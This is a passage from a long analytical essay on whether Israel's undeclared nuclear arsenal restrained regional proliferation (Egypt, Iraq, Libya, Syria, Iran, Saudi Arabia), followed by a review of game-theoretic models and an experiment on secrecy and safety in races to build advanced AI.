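Opacity explains little of Egypt's restraint before 1967. For most of that time Israel had no bomb to declare, and the Egyptian effort failed because of indecision, rivalry among officials and foreign refusals to help. Between 1967 and 1973 Egypt would probably have been too poor to start a serious programme even if Israel had announced its weapons, though an announcement could have made Nasser press Moscow harder for protection.

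The case that opacity restrained Egypt is strongest for the years 1974 to 1981. Egyptian leaders were by then sure that Israel had the bomb, foreign governments were offering reactors, and Egypt had not yet ratified the NPT. If Israel had declared its weapons, the officers and diplomats who opposed ratification would have had a stronger argument, and Sadat would have found it harder to defend both the treaty and the peace with Israel. But Sadat also wanted American support, foreign investment and nuclear electricity, and most of his advisers favoured ratification. Opacity probably made it easier for him to ratify, but there is little evidence that he would have chosen a bomb without it. Since 1981 the NPT and the American alliance have given Egypt strong reasons for restraint whatever Israel says.

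Egyptian records could change this judgment. The papers of Boutros-Ghali's commission might show whether anyone argued that Egypt could safely ratify the NPT because Israel had not admitted to having the bomb. Nasser's files from 1959 and 1960 would show whether he had seen Howeidy's photographs and believed them before Ben-Gurion spoke. The most useful document would be an Egyptian plan for responding to an Israeli declaration, written for ministers rather than foreign diplomats. Evron's claim about Egypt would be much stronger if the plan included a weapons programme, but if it included only protests and withdrawal from the treaty, Israel's silence probably mattered less than he thinks.

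## The neighbours that started nuclear programmes anyway

Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all joined the NPT but still started nuclear weapons programmes, as Mark Fitzpatrick points out in his article for the Stimson Center. Israel's silence about its own weapons did not stop them. Whether they would have tried harder if Israel had declared its bomb depends on why they wanted one. Iraq is the only one of the four whose leader left a large record of his private explanations.

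### Saddam Hussein's reasons

Iraq bought a research reactor from the Soviet Union in the late 1950s and joined the NPT in 1969. According to Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), Iraqi officials began to consider a weapon as early as 1971 because they feared an Israeli arsenal. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, took charge of Iraq's Atomic Energy Committee in 1973. He tried to buy a French gas-graphite reactor that could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France would sell him only a research reactor, Osirak, which was much less suited to producing plutonium. Saddam nevertheless said publicly in September 1975 that, whatever its official purpose, the purchase was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

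During and after the 2003 invasion, American forces captured millions of Iraqi state records, including recordings of Saddam's meetings. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) used them to argue that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons mainly for offensive purposes. He hoped to fight a long conventional war to drive Israel out of the territories it had occupied in 1967, and he thought Israel's bomb was an obstacle to this.

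The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011) quotes Saddam telling a military audience in 1978 that as soon as Arab armies deployed, Israel would threaten to hit them with an atomic bomb. He said the Arabs would have to stop unless they had a bomb and could make the same threat in return, in which case "the Israeli atom will not end the Arabs". The paper also quotes him telling senior Baath party officials in March 1979, the day after Egypt and Israel signed their peace treaty, that Iraq should press the Soviet Union for a single weapon. The Iraqi and Syrian armies could then fight a "patient war", taking back the Golan Heights a few metres at a time. He spoke of fighting for twelve months and losing 50,000 men, though he did not expect to be ready within five years.

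The plan was amateurish. Saddam never explained how he would supply an army so far from Iraq, or why Israel would not treat an attack on the Golan as the start of an invasion. He may have been boasting to his officers and party colleagues. But Raad Hamdani, an officer he later came to trust, believed he meant it, and Saddam went on to invade Iran and Kuwait with very little preparation.

Saddam had defensive reasons too. In a recording from late 1981, he predicted that Baghdad would one day suffer an atomic attack, and that Israel would teach the Iranians to use chemical and biological weapons against Iraq. His housing minister reported at the same meeting that the government had finished 35 large shelters, each for 1,500 people. Saddam also expected a bomb to support Iraq's claim to lead the Arab world and, according to a Marine Corps University study, to help legitimise his rule at home.

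Israel's arsenal was therefore a major motive for Iraq's nuclear programme, at least in the 1970s. This supports Zeev Maoz's claim that the arsenal set off a regional race, although Maoz mostly has frightened neighbours in mind, whereas Saddam wanted a bomb so that he would be free to attack Israel. If Israel had had no bomb, he would not have had this reason to want one, but Iran and his own prestige would still have been reasons.

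An Israeli announcement would probably have made little difference to Saddam. He treated the Israeli bomb as a fact in 1978 and had already promised an Arab one. His army made the same assumption. An Iraqi military manual described by the Washington Institute called it "not far-fetched" that Israel might use nuclear weapons in a future war, and for years Iraqi training concentrated on protecting troops from them. Saddam's own reasons for building a bomb were already strong enough without the humiliation or extra fear an announcement might have caused.

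Israel's silence about when it would use the bomb may have mattered more than its silence about having one. Saddam assumed that Israel would threaten a nuclear strike at the first Arab deployment, whereas Israeli planners in the 1960s had considered using the bomb only in much more desperate situations. If Israel had published those limits, Saddam might have seen less need for a bomb to recover the Golan, and he would have had less reason to put off the war.

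### Sabotage and the strike on Osirak

Israel tried to stop the Iraqi programme long before it bombed the reactor. According to Fuhrmann in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Israeli officials proposed a joint attack on Iraq's nuclear sites to Iran in 1977, but the Shah was not interested. In April 1979 Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant in La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, damaging two reactor cores that France was about to send to Iraq. Reiter adds that Israel may also have been responsible for the murders of an Egyptian engineer and two Iraqi engineers who worked on the programme. Iran's new government attacked the Osirak reactor in 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, but did little damage.

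On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor before it had begun operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin defended the raid by saying that Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction and use them against Israelis. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) traces what became known as the Begin doctrine to this decision. Israel was thus quite open about its readiness to attack preventively, but still said nothing about the arsenal those attacks protected.

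Experts still disagree about whether Osirak could have produced a bomb. Reiter collects estimates of how much plutonium Iraq could have made there each year if nobody had stopped it. The CIA estimated about 1 kilogram, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so one weapon would have taken Iraq five years by the CIA's estimate and less than eight months by Israel's.

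Iraq would also have had to hide the work from French technicians who were at the reactor every day. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving heavy, highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times. It would have used more fuel than normal research, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped sending it. Roger Richter, a former International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) official, was less confident. He and other critics pointed out that Iraq had kept IAEA inspectors out for several months after the Iranian raid. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the agency later accounted for all the fuel.

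In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) drew on new Iraqi sources and found that the Osirak raid "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist", while forcing Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method. USC Dornsife quotes her as calling the earlier Iraqi effort "both directionless and disorganized". Ten years after the raid, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was nearly able to build a nuclear weapon.

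Saddam had held the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. Three months after the raid, Saddam brought him back to the programme, which Jafar eventually ran. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and a budget of $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the NPT on Jafar's advice, because leaving would have revealed its intentions, and inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the new work went on elsewhere.

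The raid could trigger a weapons programme, even though Saddam had wanted a bomb for years, most likely because he had not yet organised people to design and build one. He had only bought equipment that might help to make a bomb and talked about how he would use it. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, claimed instead that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. But the former weapons inspector David Albright, who had once written an article with Hamza, came to think that Hamza exaggerated his experiences.

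Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the raid the best available. Tamsett argued that destroying Osirak forced Iraq to give up plutonium and switch to enriching uranium, which it had not mastered by 1991. Reiter thinks inspectors would have prevented Iraq from using Osirak's plutonium anyway. He also argues that Iraqi scientists had not solved the problems of designing a bomb, which they would have faced with either material. In August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and planned to build a thousand. Jafar expected to have enough material for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. The Gulf War and the UN inspections that followed ended the programme.

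Braut-Hegghammer's article appeared in the same issue of International Security as Brands and Palkki's, and readers could draw opposite lessons from the two. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, Saddam's private words make a better case for preventive action than Israeli officials could have made at the time. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* cites Braut-Hegghammer's findings as a warning against attacking Iran. Israel could have had good reason to fear an Iraqi bomb and still made one more likely by bombing the reactor.

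The biggest increase in Iraq's effort therefore followed an Israeli attack. No Israeli disclosure is known to have had a comparable effect. After the raid, Saddam asked Jafar why Israel could develop nuclear weapons when Iraq could not, and said Iraq needed something to deter further aggression. The raid had humiliated him publicly, which is close to the pressure Evron describes. But a secret programme could not restore his reputation, so fear of another attack probably mattered more.

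While Iraq had no bomb, Saddam relied partly on chemical weapons to deter Israel from using its nuclear weapons. In 1991 he fired about forty conventionally armed missiles at Israel, and recordings show that he expected his chemical warheads to discourage a nuclear reply. The National Interest's *If Israel Attacks* describes a secret meeting in England at which Israel warned that an Iraqi city would be in ashes within forty minutes if a single chemical warhead landed on Israel. No chemical warhead did, though it is difficult to say whether this warning was decisive, since the United States had also threatened Iraq. The warning does suggest that opacity restricted public nuclear threats more than private ones.

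### Libya and Syria

Muammar Gaddafi's reasons for wanting a bomb are harder to establish. Fitzpatrick thinks Gaddafi was mainly trying to counterbalance Israel, while *Unraveling the Myth of Opacity* gives Israel little weight. Libya bought centrifuge equipment and a weapon design from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist, but its engineers made little progress with them. Gaddafi gave up the programme in December 2003 after secret talks with American and British officials. He wanted to end Libya's isolation, the United States had just overthrown Saddam, and Western governments had recently intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

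Israel said nothing about its arsenal when Gaddafi began his nuclear programme or when he ended it. An Israeli declaration might have given him a better excuse for the programme, and perhaps a larger Arab audience, but Libya would still have lacked the engineers it needed.

North Korea helped Syria build a reactor in the desert at al-Kibar, which Israeli aircraft destroyed in September 2007. Fitzpatrick believes that Syria, too, mainly wanted to balance Israel. Its government had lived with an undeclared Israeli bomb for decades and still tried to match it, which counts against the idea that Israel's silence kept hostile neighbours calm. Chellaney (2025), in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, says the raid delayed Syria's ambitions without eliminating them. However, there is no public evidence that Syria built another reactor, and civil war began there less than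 four years after the raid.

Israel also kept quiet about the raid and admitted it only in 2018. Its officials expected that President Bashar al-Assad would feel he had to retaliate if they claimed credit. Assad said the planes had hit an unused military building, and he did not strike back. This is the kind of mutual silence that Austin Carson describes in wartime, and it seems to have helped both governments avoid a war. But Assad was also much weaker than Israel and had a secret reactor to hide, and he still did not retaliate after the United States publicly described the raid and released photographs of the reactor in April 2008. The episode is better evidence of how governments avoid retaliation than of how they decide to build bombs.

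### Iran's changing reasons

Iran's nuclear programme began under the Shah, who was a quiet partner of Israel. In 1977 Israeli officials asked him to help bomb Iraq, which suggests they did not think he saw Israel's arsenal as his main danger. The Islamic government that replaced him in 1979 at first neglected the programme, then revived it during the war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988. Iraq attacked Iranian troops with chemical weapons and, from March 1984, repeatedly bombed the unfinished nuclear power station at Bushehr. Vandenbroeck dates Iran's secret exploration of uranium enrichment to the war years, and Fitzpatrick considers Iraq the original reason for Iran's interest in nuclear weapons.

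Iroon's *What Comes After the 12-Day War* says that by the late 1990s this work had grown into a large secret effort to develop the ability to make weapons, and that Iran's leaders had the bombing of Osirak very much in mind. Reiter lists Iran among the countries that learned from the raid to hide and disperse their nuclear sites. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Iran had stopped its organised weapons work in 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq. Iran kept developing enrichment, which left it able to build a bomb fairly quickly if it decided to.

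The 2003 invasion of Iraq removed the enemy that had given Iran its first reason to want a bomb. Fitzpatrick has "no doubt" that Israel's weapons have since played a larger part in Iran's strategy. He is probably right, but his evidence is that Iranian leaders talk about those weapons a great deal, which they may do because it embarrasses Western governments. After 2003, Iran also had American troops on two of its borders, in countries whose governments the United States had just overthrown.

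An Israeli announcement probably could not have changed Iran's early programme, because Iran was arming against Iraq. It might have had more effect after 2003, by making it easier for Iranian diplomats to defend their programme and accuse the West of a double standard. But they were already doing both, and the Iranian foreign ministry treated Ehud Olmert's slip in 2006 as an admission that Israel had nuclear weapons.

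Sabotage and diplomacy slowed Iran much more visibly. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the press attributed to Israel and the United States, damaged centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant. From 2010 assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, and in 2020 they killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons work. An agreement with the United States and other powers limited enrichment from 2015, but President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Vandenbroeck argues that Iran stopped short of a weapon for political reasons, not because it lacked the technical ability.

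### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Iran's leaders hoped that being close to a bomb would protect them almost as well as having one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) examines how this strategy worked between the Hamas attacks of October 2023 and Trump's return to office in January 2025. Iranian leaders concluded that drawing attention to their nuclear capability could invite an attack, so they chose to advance their weapons research quietly while trying to calm relations abroad. The article finds that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew.

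In Baliga and Sjöström's model, doubt about whether a small power is armed can deter an attack. Iran's experience was closer to the opposite, because its enemies thought it did not yet have a bomb but might soon build one, which gave them a reason to attack before it could. Israel had gone through the same dangerous stage in the 1960s, when Egypt considered bombing Dimona, but it succeeded in building a weapon.

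Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025. An article from Georgia Tech names Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, a theoretical physicist, and Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, a former head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, among the dead, and calls the scientists potential successors to Fakhrizadeh. The United States joined in on 22 June, striking Natanz, Isfahan and the underground plant at Fordow. A ceasefire ended the war after twelve days.

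Analysts disagreed about what the attacks achieved. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, says that they effectively crippled the programme. RUSI's *Can Iran still build nuclear weapons after the US bombing?* (2025) points out that bombing buildings and killing scientists would not eliminate Iran's decades of domestic expertise. Both assessments could be right, because a country can lose most of its equipment and still know how to replace it.

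The greatest uncertainty concerns the uranium that Iran had already enriched. INSS (2025) put the stock at more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. By the IAEA's usual yardstick, that is enough for nine or ten weapons if Iran enriches it further. INSS could not tell whether Iran had moved it to secret sites or left it at the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed. A senior Israeli official told The New York Times that at least some of it had survived and lay under the rubble. Iran had also kept the IAEA from monitoring its production and storage of centrifuges since February 2021, so outsiders could not be sure how many it had left.

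This question was still open when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and began a much longer campaign. Iran fired missiles at the town of Dimona that March, so Israel's nuclear arsenal did not deter it from striking close to the reactor. Further bombing can destroy enrichment plants and equipment that survived in 2025, but it is less reliable against a few hundred kilograms of uranium that Iran can store in a small space underground. Any estimate of how soon Iran could build a bomb therefore depends on whether it can reach that uranium and whether it still has secret centrifuges.

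Some analysts had predicted that attacks would make Iran more determined. Messmer (2024), in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme*, cited Osirak as a warning and thought a strike would strengthen the Iranians who wanted a bomb. Chellaney wrote during the June war that Israel might have made an Iranian bomb inevitable. The comparison with Iraq has limits. Saddam had ten years to build in secret, while Iran's enemies had shown within nine months that they would attack again. Iran also started with far more knowledge and material than Iraq had in 1981, so a serious effort could succeed more quickly if its leaders managed to hide it.

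The wars also intensified the debate in Iran about leaving the NPT. In late June 2025 the parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and some legislators called for Iran to leave the treaty. They argued that membership had not protected Iran, since a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty had attacked it while its declared sites were under inspection. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in July that Iran remained committed to the treaty. Supporters of withdrawal could cite the 2026 attacks as another example.

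Iran has a strong practical argument for staying in the NPT. It would have to give three months' notice before leaving, and Israel or the United States could take the notice as proof that Iran had decided to build a bomb. Jafar gave Saddam much the same advice in 1981. If Iran does leave, it will presumably blame the attacks and Israel's position outside the treaty, and it can do so whether or not Israel has admitted to having nuclear weapons. An official Israeli admission would make the complaint easier to put to other governments, but the decision-makers in Tehran already believe the arsenal exists.

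### Saudi Arabia's condition

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS in March 2018 that Saudi Arabia did not want a nuclear weapon but would follow suit as soon as possible if Iran developed one. He repeated the point to Fox News in September 2023. By then, Israel had held an undeclared arsenal for about half a century, during which Saudi Arabia had no known weapons programme.

The crown prince spoke only of Iran having a bomb, without saying that Iran would have to announce or test it. Taken literally, his words mean that an undeclared Iranian bomb would be enough for Saudi Arabia to seek its own, in which case who owns the weapon matters more to the Saudis than whether it is acknowledged. Defenders of opacity could still cite the Saudi position as evidence, since the Saudis tolerated Israel's undeclared bomb and threatened to match an Iranian one that might be announced.

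The simplest explanation is that the Saudis feared Iran more than Israel. Saudi Arabia and Iran had competed for influence across the region for decades and supported opposite sides in Yemen's civil war. Israel had never seriously threatened Saudi Arabia. Both governments opposed Iran and relied on American protection, and in 2023 they were discussing diplomatic relations. Saudi Arabia therefore had little reason to build a bomb against Israel, whatever Israel said about its own arsenal.

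Israel once mattered more in Saudi calculations. Reiter mentions that after the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay for a new one. The Saudis were supporting an Arab government that Israel had attacked, and Iraq called the reactor peaceful, so the agreement does not show that they wanted an Iraqi bomb. But it shows that they would spend money to answer a public Israeli challenge. If Israel had declared its weapons in the 1970s or 1980s, Saudi Arabia might have been more willing to pay for another country's programme than to start its own.

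Saudi threats are also a bargaining tactic. The crown prince wanted American security guarantees and permission to enrich uranium, and warning about an Iranian bomb helped him ask for both. Saudi Arabia also sought protection elsewhere, signing a mutual defence agreement in September 2025 with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. Neither government has clearly said whether the agreement covers their use. The crown prince's statements are good evidence that he considered Iran dangerous, but weaker evidence that he would build a bomb.

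### Egypt and Iran compared

In *Unintended Survivability*, a doctoral dissertation at Virginia Tech, ElSayed Ghannam (2022) compares the nuclear decisions of Egypt and Iran from 1955 to 2021 to try to explain why two countries that faced the same Israeli policy behaved so differently. He considers the balance of conventional forces, how far each country could rely on an ally, and what its leaders thought nuclear weapons were useful for. He also asks whether each government was reacting to Israel's weapons or to its posture, meaning the way Israel presents and uses them. This is close to the distinction between the effect of the arsenal and the effect of opacity.

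Ghannam separates reactions to Israel from reactions to the Indian and Pakistani bombs and to Iraq's nuclear ambitions. Without that separation, a historian could easily attribute to Israel decisions that Iran made because of Iraq. Ghannam also pays more attention to the Shah than most writers do, and finds it puzzling that Iran worried about the nuclear ambitions of Israel, a close regional partner. The Shah's support for a nuclear-free zone in 1974 suggests that even a friendly government could object to Israel's arsenal, though it did so through diplomacy.

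In 1979 Egypt made peace with Israel and began to receive large amounts of American aid and weapons. That same year, Iran's revolution turned the United States from its protector into an enemy, and Iran then fought Iraq for eight years with few reliable suppliers. Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981, while Iran went on to develop enrichment in secret. Ghannam suggests that a state facing a nuclear monopoly may use its position to bargain for strong conventional forces. Egypt could do this because it had a powerful ally with weapons to offer, but Iran largely could not.

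Israel was equally silent towards both countries, so its silence cannot by itself explain why one gave up the nuclear option and the other kept it. The silence could still have helped persuade Egypt to give up the option, since the Egyptian government wanted American friendship and needed to avoid a public challenge from Israel. The comparison cannot show whether it did, because neither country ever faced a declared Israeli bomb.

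### Force, sabotage and American pressure

*If Israel Attacks* argues that challengers to Israel's nuclear monopoly have appeared repeatedly and that Israel has thwarted each one. This explanation of the monopoly does not depend on opacity. The paper attributes even the failure of Egypt's programme partly to Israeli sabotage, along with technical difficulties and Soviet unwillingness to share technology.

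Syria is the best example of an attack stopping a nuclear programme, since Israel destroyed its only known reactor in one night. The evidence from Iraq is mixed. Israel's 1981 raid may have increased Iraq's effort, and the programme ended because of the 1991 war, which Iraq had started for other reasons. Libya gave up its programme under Western pressure, without an Israeli attack. Iran has suffered sabotage, sanctions, assassinations and two wars, and its programme may not be over. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that the evidence does not support claims that air strikes always work. It warns that strikes can push a programme underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

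Israel's own attacks therefore do not fully explain how it kept its nuclear monopoly. Together with American pressure and American wars, they explain the failure of these four programmes far better than Israel's silence does. Silence could only have affected a government's wish for a bomb, and all four governments wanted one enough to break a treaty.

Evron could answer that opacity mainly affected countries that never started a programme. Israeli attacks do not directly explain why Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey have no bomb, because they had no programme for Israel to attack. Fear of attack may have deterred some governments, since Begin had announced his policy publicly. But while Israel's opacity was the same for every country in the region, their nuclear choices also divide fairly neatly according to their relations with Washington. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran after 1979 had no American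 protection, while Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the smaller Gulf monarchies and Turkey did. Egypt gave up its nuclear option as it moved from the first group to the second.

This pattern is hard to explain if Israel's silence was mostly what kept the region calm, but it does not prove that American protection was the cause. Friends of the United States were usually on better terms with Israel too, so they had less reason to fear its weapons. Some could not have built a bomb even if they had wanted one.

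Silence may also have made American pressure easier to apply, because the United States did not have to defend a declared Israeli arsenal while asking Egypt and Saudi Arabia to stay in the NPT. Opacity could have limited the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by making that pressure easier. The thirty House Democrats who wrote to Marco Rubio believe silence now weakens American policy. But the Saudi crown prince has said his decision depends on Iran, and an American statement about Dimona would not change what Iran can build.

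## What models of AI races say about hiding a lead

Several game theorists have modelled how competitors in a race to build advanced AI might behave when they can or cannot see each other's progress. Historians cannot vary what Israel's neighbours knew about its weapons to make the same comparison. In the models, each competitor can move faster by taking fewer precautions, which risks an accident that harms everyone. This differs from the risk that a neighbour decides to build a bomb, but the models can still be used to study whether a leader makes its rivals more reckless by revealing how far ahead it is.

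### Racing to the Precipice

Much of this work builds on a model proposed in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random from between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and the other teams' precautions don't affect this risk.

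A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with recklessness. A team gains at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If µ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest this way when the strongest keeps all its precautions. If µ is 10, it usually cannot.

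Armstrong and colleagues calculate how much safety the teams choose under three conditions. For two teams, the results are:

- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of µ/(2e).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(1 + e).
- If both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses Δ/e.

A team chooses full safety whenever its formula gives more than 1. In the public case, the leader takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the other team to cut corners and overtake it.

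Suppose that e is 1, µ is 2, and the two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.2. If both capabilities are public, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses 0.7 and still wins, and the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. If neither team knows either capability, both choose full safety.

Now suppose the weaker team's capability is only 0.2. With public information, the leader sees that nobody can catch it and takes every precaution. With private information, the leader cannot know this and still runs a 30 per cent risk. Public information therefore makes a race safer when one team is far ahead, but more dangerous when the teams are close.

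The table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible pairs of capabilities, calculated from the same model.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

With two teams, public information is more dangerous than private information when µ, the importance of skill, is high enough. The threshold is 1 at maximum enmity and about 1.7 at an enmity of 0.5. Below the threshold, public information is no more dangerous than private information at maximum enmity, and it is safer at lower enmity.

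When capabilities are private, teams that know they are weak cut the most corners, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Such wins become rare as µ grows. When capabilities are public, even two strong teams will take large risks if they are evenly matched, and evenly matched teams are more common than pairs of weak ones.

In the AI race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. But a project that hides its lead usually knows its own capability, so the relevant comparison is between private information, where each team knows only its own capability, and public information, where every team knows everyone's. Either can be more dangerous, so the model only partly supports their summary that information increases the danger. Armstrong and colleagues also warn in a footnote that secrecy can interfere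 with trust and make it harder for teams to reach agreements.

### Adding luck to the race

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds chance. Two states compete, and if their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))), where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, and 88 per cent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches certainty and the model approaches the earlier one.

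Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because a state gains more by cutting corners. Public information is safer than private information when m is low, but can be more dangerous when m is high. In the main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the two are equally dangerous when m is about 6. The difference does not keep growing as m rises above that point. When luck plays no part, the earlier formulas give a disaster risk of about 49 per cent whether information is public or private.

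Luck affects a race differently when capabilities are public than when they are private, because different competitors cause the danger. Evenly matched rivals who can see each other's capabilities know exactly how little they would gain by cutting corners once luck matters, so they quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that expect to be behind, and they change their behaviour more slowly.

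Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in a technology's development and to rise as scientists learn what works. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and American spending then rose sharply. The example fits their prediction, but the United States had also entered the war, which alone gave it reason to spend more and publish less.

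They also apply the model to cases in which one side misjudged the other. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American officials could not check this, and the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4. This is a clear example of worst-case inference, and it shows how a rival can react badly to a lead it cannot measure. But the United States kept building after it learned the truth, and had more than a thousand missiles by 1965.

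Their example of a race under public information is the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. The United States had known about the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower did not treat the American programme as urgent until after the launch. The first American satellite followed within four months. American officials learned something new about Soviet progress from Sputnik, but it also embarrassed them in front of the world. The model includes only what they learned, whereas defenders of opacity are mainly concerned with the embarrassment.

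South Africa is the example closest to Israel. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit its secrecy with preventing a race, since rivals did not know how far behind they were. The evidence for this is weak, because South Africa's neighbours could not have built a bomb anyway and the two superpowers already had enormous arsenals.

### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

In both of these models, competitors choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other. In two papers from 2026, firms can react to each other over time, and secrecy looks considerably worse.

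*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each keep advancing until they stop for good. As long as either continues, there is a growing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Beyond a certain point, each would rather stop if the other did too. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and want to stop too.

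If news that a firm has stopped reaches its rival slowly, the firm that stops first loses ground while the rival carries on and the danger continues. When detection is slow enough, both firms may race for ever, making disaster certain. Faster detection is not always better if each firm suspects that the other might never stop, because a firm may then prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. At intermediate levels of trust, an increase in transparency can at first make an early stop impossible to sustain, though a larger increase makes it possible again.

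*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models hidden progress between firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research improves at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than the firms' maximum speed of 1. Firms avoid all risk if they advance no faster than safety research. But each can see only the models its rival has released, which lag behind the rival's internal work by a time L. A firm that breaks an arrangement to keep to the safe pace can therefore race unseen for time L and build a lead of L(1 − g).

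Suppose, using invented values, that steady restraint is worth 0.40 to each firm. Under the model's formulas, a firm that breaks the arrangement might get 0.36 if its rival notices at once and 0.44 if the rival never notices. Restraint can then last only if the rival would notice quickly. Firms race however short the lag in detection if the risk of disaster is low enough, and they can sustain restraint despite a long lag if the risk is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator.

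These results are compatible with those of Armstrong and colleagues because they concern different hidden facts. In the earlier model, a rival that cannot see the leader's capability may not realise that the race is close. The newer models hide the leader's current actions, so a rival cannot reward it for slowing down. A leader that hides both might avoid provoking a close race, but it would also be unable to show its restraint.

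Other extensions deal less with hiding. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses only the public-information case of the original model. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) concentrate on market structure and resources, and find that in a large enough market firms race even when they expect success to leave them worse off. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines the gap between a leader and a laggard. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version found that a larger gap reduces the danger when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. If so, a hostile rival may not become more careful when it learns that it is far behind.

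### Experiments with human and AI players

Models of this kind assume that players calculate their best choice correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They paired participants for a race of at least five rounds. In each round a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely, advance one and a half steps and earn a higher immediate reward. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

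The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent did, with nearly twice the odds in the main regressions. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this finding is less secure because in the full regressions it was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for each player's first choice.

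If fear of falling behind makes people reckless, hiding a lead might keep the side that is behind calm. The experiment did not test this, because participants could always see their opponent's moves. Participants who could not see those moves might have thought they were further behind than they were. The experiment also differed from the models in that a setback affected only the player who had taken the risks, while the models assume a shared disaster.

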